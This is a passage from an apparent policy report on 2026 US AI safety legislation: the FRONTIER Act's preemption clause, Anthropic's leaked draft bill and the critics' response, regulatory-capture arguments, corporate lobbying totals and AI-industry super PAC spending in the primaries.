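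### Section 9(b)

In return for the companies' safety duties, Section 9(b) would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, or incident reporting. Representative Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section was aimed at.

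The word "new" could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones or duties that states create after the bill passes. SB 53 would survive under the second reading, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' summary.

States could still pass laws to protect children, laws about how companies and individuals use AI, and general laws that don't single out AI developers. AB 2013 would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risks. Copyright holders would have lost that law under the June draft, so they had less to fear in July. The new bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, but California's would probably stand because the bill doesn't list whistleblowing among the three areas.

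The July revision would override far fewer state laws than the June version, but it had no end date, whereas the June override would have ended after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the revision would permanently restrict states and might accidentally override laws that protect patients and consumers. For example, its section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without saying that the incident must be catastrophic, so a state that required developers of medical AI to report injured patients might break federal law.

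### Who accepted the bargain

The groups that had fought the moratorium together now had to decide how much they would give up for a federal safety rule. Five days after Lori Trahan introduced the bill, her office published *What They're Saying*, which quoted praise from nine organizations.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". A year earlier, Bullock had co-written the legal analysis that helped defeat the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had helped lead the coalition against the moratorium, said the bill was "meaningfully better" than the June draft but that "some important issues remain". Secure AI Now said the bill wasn't perfect but was the strongest federal one so far.

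The Foundation for American Innovation, which had dismissed Blackburn's draft as a non-starter, also praised the FRONTIER Act. It liked that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and uses outside verifiers instead of detailed government rules. Because both this think tank and Encode praised the bill, it has a better claim to be a real compromise than Blackburn's draft, whose supporters mostly praised different clauses.

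But the "broad coalition" in Trahan's announcement consisted largely of people who work on AI policy, and it included no unions or trade associations. Fathom, one of the nine, has promoted independent verification in several states, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing. The bill would turn both organizations' main idea into law, so their support is less surprising, though that doesn't make their judgment wrong.

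AVERI also found a serious flaw. Section 9(b) has no delayed starting date, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire their first auditors. For up to a year, a company might therefore have no legal duty to have a safety plan, in California or anywhere else. AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

The sponsors' most useful convert was Public Knowledge, a consumer group. It had opposed the June draft because it thought the override of state law went too far, but it called the July bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to an *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. This suggests that at least some of the June opposition was to the draft's terms rather than to preemption itself.

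The position of the unions and most of the other groups in the June letter is harder to judge, because the letter addressed a draft that the sponsors later changed. The July bill threatened these groups less, since it left states free to regulate how employers use AI, but it also offered them little, because rules on catastrophic risk do not address layoffs or deepfakes. In 2025 they and the safety advocates had needed each other to save the same state laws. Now a safety group could give up SB 53, a law it cared about, for a federal version, while a union that had only endorsed SB 53 would get nothing in return.

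### Why trade associations held back

The trade associations had asked Congress for a single rulebook for years, which gave them reason to welcome section 9(b). But CCIA was not among the organizations that Trahan quoted, and its own arguments may explain why.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate relied on CCIA's own assumptions. In the same analysis, the economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

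The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act named only three state laws as targets. Most of the 131 laws would have stayed in force, along with whatever states passed next on hiring, chatbots or deepfakes. In May 2026, CCIA had asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning that it would add to "a fragmented regulatory environment", but the governor signed it. The FRONTIER Act would have left much of a law like SB 5 in force. Its sponsors were asking CCIA to accept outside audits and daily fines in exchange for relief from three state laws that many of its members don't have to follow, because they don't train frontier models.

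The largest developers had more to gain because they are subject to all three state safety laws. Complying with one federal law would be simpler, even if it were somewhat stricter.

### The Senate talks

The Senate was working on a different bill. Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would handle the bill, was also involved. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

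By the next day the talks looked shakier. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described public objections from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who had joined Blackburn in 2025 to strip out the moratorium. Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not part of the talks. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor she called for "independent testing and real safeguards".

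Cantwell asked for stronger safety duties in exchange for overriding state law, much as Steinhauser had in June, but she did not reject the bargain itself. Her view mattered because the bill would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and other Democrats were likely to notice if their most senior member on the Commerce Committee called it too weak.

Demanding more safety duties in exchange for overriding state law would have lost Republican votes, though. Thune himself wondered whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. The White House had asked for national rules in March, but six months later the president was attacking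 the idea of safety duties, which Democrats wanted in return.

Meanwhile, Trahan looked for allies outside the leadership. In mid-September she spoke at an event in Washington that also featured Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, and said her bill should "just be the start". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting a separate bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

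### The change to a floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of the House in the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revision changed section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal bill. The full text had not been published by November 29.

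Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor twice a year to judge whether the developer's safety plan is good enough. Suppose also that a company in that state earned $600 million last year and $1 billion over the past three years, and has spent $3 billion on AI. The company would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, but not very large.

| Federal law | Could the state enforce its rule? | What the company would face |
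|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The state's audits twice a year |
| June draft | Not for three years | Federal duties only, then the state's audits as well |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No, with no end date | One audit a year of whether it follows its own plan |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Yes | The state's audits twice a year and the yearly federal one |

Under the July version, the state would lose the only outside check on the quality of this company's plan. It would lose much less if the company were very large, because a federal verifier would then have to examine the plan at least every six months. Section 9(b) would weaken oversight mainly for companies in the middle, which can spend billions of dollars on AI and still fall below the top tier.

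The floor is less simple than the table implies, because a state rule can be tougher than the federal one in one way and weaker in another. For example, a state's auditor might judge the plan's quality but come only every two years. If the final text doesn't say how to compare such rules, companies and states will probably argue about it in court, as lawyers expected them to do over the "undue burden" test in 2025.

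Safety advocates and states would gain the most from the change. It would resolve most of the complaints about permanence, and stronger state laws would no longer lapse before the federal duties began. States that have passed no safety law would get a safety rule for the first time. States would also keep the power to go further, as unions and consumer groups want.

With a federal floor, AI companies would lose most of what the bargain offered them. A floor overrides only weaker state laws, and a company that has to meet the stricter federal standard anyway gains almost nothing when those laws disappear. Companies would still get the limits on emergency orders and perhaps more uniform definitions. But a trade association that was lukewarm about the July version has little reason to lobby for this one.

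That could hurt safety advocates as well. The new Democratic majority may be able to pass the bill in the House without much help from industry, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The 2025 moratorium would have overridden state laws without creating any federal duties. The November version nearly reverses that, and it may also struggle to win enough votes from the side that gets nothing.

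Neither version is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, LegiScan showed no action on H.R. 9925 since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. In early December, its sponsors had a few weeks left before the bill expired at the end of this Congress.

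## The leading AI companies as allies and opponents

While the FRONTIER Act sat in committee, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a safety bill of its own. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026, and some of Anthropic's usual allies were furious because they thought it was too weak. Other critics had long accused the company of wanting rules so strict that its competitors couldn't survive them.

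### The claim that companies want rules to shut out rivals

Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of this accusation in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's term "Baptists" for people who sincerely feared AI, and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out startups and open-source developers. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

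Andreessen had some grounds for suspicion. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Andreessen also had money at stake, since his firm invests in AI startups.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and audits. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup earning $10 million. If enough startups give up to bring the large company an extra $50 million in profit, it gains $45 million after compliance costs. It therefore has a financial incentive to lobby for the rule, even if the rule makes nobody safer.

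By this reasoning, large companies can be expected to support costly rules and to want those rules to cover small firms. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup in the example pays nothing, and the large company spends $5 million without gaining an advantage over the startup.

### How five companies responded to actual bills

"Unclear" in this table means that a company's own position is hard to establish, partly because trade associations did much of the lobbying.

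| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then called it probably worthwhile | Opposed | Opposed | Unclear |
| SB 53 (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Unclear | Supported, by its own account | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moratorium on state laws (2025) | Wanted federal law to override state rules | Opposed | In favor | In favor | In favor |
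| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Unclear, but published its own federal plan | Circulated its own draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The first prediction fits the evidence poorly. SB 1047 imposed the heaviest duties of the three state bills and had the least company support. Dario Amodei recalled in a post on December 7, 2026, that all the big companies had disliked it far more than they usually dislike legislation, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). The milder SB 53 had more company support, and Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* noted.

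The moratorium is even harder to reconcile with Andreessen's claim. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. A company that wanted state paperwork to hold back startups would not ask Congress to block state AI rules for ten years.

A defender of the claim could answer that large companies want federal rules, as Altman did in 2023, and oppose state laws only because they are the wrong kind of rules. Most of the companies' positions on the FRONTIER Act, in the bottom row of the table, are unclear, so they can't confirm or refute this. Illinois's SB 315 supports this defense better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but apart from its audits it added little to their existing duties.

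The second prediction fails more clearly, because all of these safety bills used size thresholds to exempt small firms from their heaviest duties. Anthropic (2026) also proposed such thresholds in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but no ordinary startup would meet the revenue or spending test.

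David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The objection is reasonable for a threshold based on computing power alone, since a small firm might eventually cross it as training gets cheaper, but a revenue or spending test largely addresses this problem.

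### A narrower version of the claim

Size thresholds protect startups but not large rivals. A law like SB 53 requires little new work from a company that already publishes safety plans and more from one that doesn't, as Anthropic's argument for the bill implied. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Amodei was telling investors in his June 2026 policy essay that Anthropic's early compliance was an advantage.

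Mandatory testing could also hurt companies that publish their models' weights, because they have fewer ways to make a model safe. Anthropic has published no open-weight models and did not sign the July 2026 letter defending them. Masnick (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google had not signed at first either, but did so days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. The three leading developers of closed models were therefore the slowest to defend open ones, as the narrower claim would predict.

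Amodei acknowledged the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that Anthropic argues for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Ojha defended him in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* on the grounds that he was making the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This counts against the idea that Anthropic took up regulation to protect a lead, but it doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company in second place can also gain from rules that slow the leader.

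Anthropic could both believe in the rules and profit from them. Whether its commercial interests have weakened the rules matters more for safety, and on that question the evidence suggests a different kind of regulatory capture.

### The rival account: weaker, later or national

Many people who work on AI policy have worried more about companies getting rid of strict rules than about companies securing them. Kevin Wei and colleagues recorded this view in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. They defined capture as an industry bending regulation to serve private interests over the public's.

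The experts mainly worried that capture would leave the country with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the industry's influence over academic research in 10, and its control of information in nine. Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and the industry's influence over the media each came up in seven.

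Seventeen interviews can show what informed people feared, but not how often those fears came true. The study also predates the fights over SB 53, the moratorium and the FRONTIER Act, so those fights are a fair test of whether the fears were justified.

These cases mostly support the experts' view. SB 53 lost its outside audits, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The moratorium would have delayed state rules for a decade. In Illinois, OpenAI testified for a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes.

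A company can also accept safety rules in principle but ask for a national version that replaces the states' laws. OpenAI published a federal plan in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that the plan spelled out preemption of state laws far more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the definitions of its thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption before working out those details, state laws could disappear well before anyone knew how to enforce the federal rules.

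But Anthropic doesn't fit this account neatly either. It publicly fought the 2025 moratorium. After California, it also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, according to Amodei's December post. A company that only wanted weaker rules would have left those states alone. This is partly why its draft federal bill was such a shock.

### What Anthropic's draft would have done

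In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating advanced AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He wrote that models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards. Anthropic published its framework alongside the essay, and a company spokesperson later said that the draft bill represented the framework's proposals.

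The comparison below draws on the framework and on two accounts of the draft: Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, in the newsletter Transformer; and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, published October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators who certify their independence; government develops standards and explores licensing | Evaluators who register and certify themselves; no standards or licenses |
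| Who pays them | Government or pooled funding, to keep them independent of any one developer | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| How to stop a model | Several options, from direct agency bans to lawsuits with temporary emergency measures | Only a court order, which the Commerce Department must request |
| Keeping rules up to date | Yearly review of which developers to cover, and possibly new agency rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
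| State law | Overridden only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The draft was weaker than the framework in almost every row. The framework had warned about "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator, and had suggested rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones to developers. By the framework's test, a bill without such measures would have been too weak to justify overriding state law.

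The process for stopping a model would have been slow. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department could not have ordered the company to do anything, so it would have had to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

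The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model and defend the decision in court afterwards.

Aviation regulation works in nearly the opposite way. An aircraft maker has to show the regulator that a new plane is safe before it can carry passengers. Under the draft, the company could have released its model and left the government to prove the model was dangerous.

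### The critics' case

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objected most to the unlicensed evaluators. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't prevent this, because an evaluator that gave harsh reviews could still lose next year's contract.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that judges would have had to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make it even harder to get a court order restricting frontier models. Florida had asked a judge for roughly that kind of order against OpenAI a month earlier.

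Hashim also argued that, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, politicians were more willing to regulate than when Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act. A weaker bill from the company best known for safety could waste that opportunity. The bill would have overridden the main state laws and fixed the federal rules in place, so only Congress could have made them stricter later.

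Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on how companies protect their systems, and it addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. The two bills were mostly alike on preemption, since the FRONTIER Act had not yet been changed to set a floor that states could exceed. These provisions are advantages, particularly those on containment, but they would do little good if nobody could act on a warning in time.

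Critics attributed the draft to Anthropic's recent trouble with the government. Export controls had led the company to switch off two of its models in June, and Hashim thought it was now focused on protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". That fear would be understandable, but it would also be a commercial reason for weakening a safety rule, unrelated to shutting out startups. Every frontier developer, including Anthropic's largest competitors, would have gained the same protection.

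### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. He said that congressional staff had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, that Anthropic had shown the draft to only a few offices, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

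He promised to revise the preemption section, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any safety bill that didn't limit regulation elsewhere. That describes the Senate fairly, but it supports accepting preemption in exchange for strong duties, and the draft's duties were weak.

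Cimino argued that the power to stop models is so large that it needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the process to emergency orders under workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

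Cimino also said that the draft would not change the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the draft would not have prevented a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June, and the company would have weakened the safety rule without getting much protection in return.

As Cimino said, the harm thresholds came from California law. But SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion mainly to define which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft would have used them to determine when the government could use the bill to stop a model. A high threshold matters much more for stopping models, because a model likely to kill 40 people would have fallen below it. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the figures.

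Amodei went further in his December post, saying that his team had gone beyond its task by turning the ideas into a complete document, that the preemption language was too broad, and that he had never read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. This is hard to reconcile with the company's first response, in October, when its spokesperson described the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

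### What safety advocates gain and risk

An AI company can give safety advocates things they can't easily get elsewhere. It knows which tests are practical, and its endorsement can lend a bill credibility, as Anthropic's did with SB 53. It has lawyers and lobbyists in states where safety groups have few staff, including several Republican-run states. Anthropic also funds election groups that oppose the industry's own groups.

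Winning an AI company's support can require weakening the bill. In 2024, Amodei believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral. According to his December post, he wrote several possible versions of the bill himself, discussed them with its sponsors and wrote most of Anthropic's letter asking for amendments. He also called the governor. The amendments weakened the bill and won Anthropic's cautious approval, but Newsom vetoed it anyway. Amodei may have been right that the bill needed a neutral company, but one company's mild approval was not enough.

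Advocates also risk letting the company decide what counts as a reasonable request. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic's draft could become the starting point for later bargaining. A senator who wants a weak law can present the safety-minded company's bill as proof that the stronger FRONTIER Act goes too far. A company may also be able to delay a bill that advocates would accept. In October 2026, Newsquawk (2026) cited a Punchbowl News report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic might have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, but the delay left the Senate with less time before the end of the session.

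A close tie to one company can also damage advocates' reputations. After Amodei's December post, critics on social media asked why the head of a private AI company was designing the laws that would govern it, and some said his real target was open-source competitors. Safety groups that endorse the same bills will face questions about his motives as well as their own.

LawAI and Encode sensibly attacked the October draft in public. Because they judged the text and not the sponsor, Anthropic couldn't count on their support, and it promised changes within a week. Bullock had already applied the same standard to Congress. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called Obernolte and Trahan's June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but said its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

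By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more than the draft contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation built on five principles. Besides risk assessments, testing and audits, he wanted evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The criticism may have changed his mind, or he may have believed this all along, as he says.

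A company's support doesn't guarantee votes. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei now says he will lobby in person in Washington and the states over the coming months. Bullock prompted the December post by writing that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws but should now be judged by their actions. By that standard, a revised draft with licensed evaluators and a quick way to suspend a model would be better evidence than another essay.

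## Lobbying and election money

Anthropic began lobbying the federal government in March 2024, long before Amodei promised to go to Washington himself. It spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. Meta spent three times as much, according to the nonprofit Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Both sums are small compared with the year's election spending. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a single network of super PACs.

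### What the companies spent in Washington

Issue One compiled these totals from the companies' federal filings.

| Organization | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | $60,000 |

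The six companies paid 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

The trade associations' totals are surprisingly low. NetChoice, which asked governors to veto both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, spent less on federal lobbying in three months than Meta spent on an average day. But a veto letter costs very little, and NetChoice's largest members have their own lobbyists in Washington.

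Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

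POGO's $7.5 million figure isn't comparable with those in the table. POGO calculated a 22 percent rise from the second quarter, which implies the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, but Issue One's figures for them add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice. Spending grew by either method. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

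Much of this money had little to do with safety rules. Axios listed the main subjects in the second-quarter filings. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, but also on export controls, cybersecurity, military purchasing, AI in health care, and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI for science. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Meta's subjects included children's online safety, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.

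In the quarter when Anthropic's lobbying spending reached a record $1.97 million, export controls led it to switch off two of its models. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, and some of the money probably went toward getting its products back on the market.

A company's lobbying total can also fall during an important policy debate. Axios (2025) reported that Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second, when Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. Meta wanted the moratorium, so the drop doesn't mean it had lost interest in AI policy.

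Issue One's tally covers technology companies and their trade associations, but not copyright holders, unions or safety groups. Totals for those groups would be hard to compare with the companies' because they include lobbying on other subjects, such as streaming and piracy for a record-label association, or pensions and health care for a union. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* focuses on AI lobbying and reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record. But that figure combines spending by clients who wanted opposite things.

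Federal filings also contain little information about the state bills that became safety laws. Anthropic reported spending $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, about a tenth of its federal total for one quarter of 2026. That spending helped pass a law the company must now obey.

Some of the most valuable access to government involves no spending that a company has to report. Issue One noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. The group also accused Meta of trying to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. If that is right, Meta tried to use a bill that bereaved parents had campaigned for as protection against their lawsuits.

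A well-funded network supported election candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, and Anthropic had publicly supported several state safety laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was therefore exaggerating about lobbying, and clearly wrong about elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### Leading the Future and Public First

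Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raises a very large sum, uses some of it to punish politicians who favor strict regulation, and uses the rest to support friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. These two networks each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

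The table draws on Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept; Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; and a press article about the primaries that the Office of Rep. Lieu posted on its website.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
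| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |
| Primaries, by early summer | 25 of its 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were waiting for their elections | Its candidates had won in 10 of 11 races |

OpenAI as a company is not among Leading the Future's main donors, but the network's money came largely from OpenAI's president and investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Meta set up its own super PACs. Issue One reported that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to them in 2025 and named one Meta California. Spending on California's legislature could affect safety rules more directly than spending on Congress, because California has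 passed an AI safety law and Congress has not.

The networks can look richer in their own announcements than in official records. In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Four months later, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White showed only $107 million for all AI-focused super PACs in federal races, according to Jenkins' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). The larger figure may include pledges, or money raised by affiliates that don't report their donations to the Federal Election Commission.

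The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to the Public First super PACs, because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". The nonprofit opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections.

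That condition is weaker than it sounds, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend $8 million on educating the public and $2 million on elections. A company then gives it $4 million for education only. The nonprofit can now move $4 million of the other donors' money from education to elections. It still spends $8 million on education and keeps its promise to the company, but its election budget triples to $6 million. This example is hypothetical, and nothing in the public record shows that Public First Action moved money in this way.

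White told WYSU that the rivalry between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The donors fit that description, but the networks also disagree about policy, with Leading the Future wanting to override the state laws that Public First wants to protect.

Voters may not have noticed the disagreement. In the Illinois primaries in March 2026, super PACs from the AI and cryptocurrency industries ran television advertisements and sent out fliers that "only occasionally alluded to their industries", according to Fortune (2026). Most of the messages were promises to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. The networks also gave their super PACs names such as American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values, which don't reveal that the spending was part of a dispute about AI. A win with such help shows that Democratic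 voters dislike Trump, but it doesn't show that they want lighter rules for AI developers.

The spending can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized another of The Intercept's findings, that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. If a report names only a new corporation, readers can't tell who ended up with the money or what it paid for.

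### The primary in New York

The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, and $21.3 million of it, or 42 percent, was for or against one person, according to Sledge. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. (Stan's figures for the two sides add up to about $23 million. The difference may come from late filings or from a different method of counting.)

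Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Public First supported Bores, who lost even though the group outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one in the race. Other issues and other donors also affected the result, and Lasher was a strong local candidate.

Bot Mutiny reported that Bores thought the money had at least made AI a more prominent issue. As a losing candidate, he had reason to look for some benefit, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) had also reported that the industry's money made AI more visible to voters. Three weeks later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

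The attack on Bores may have been meant mainly as a warning to other legislators. A legislator who is considering a safety bill and hopes to run for Congress now knows that sponsoring one could attract $8 million in hostile advertising. That legislator might drop the bill or remove its audit requirements, and election records would not show the change.

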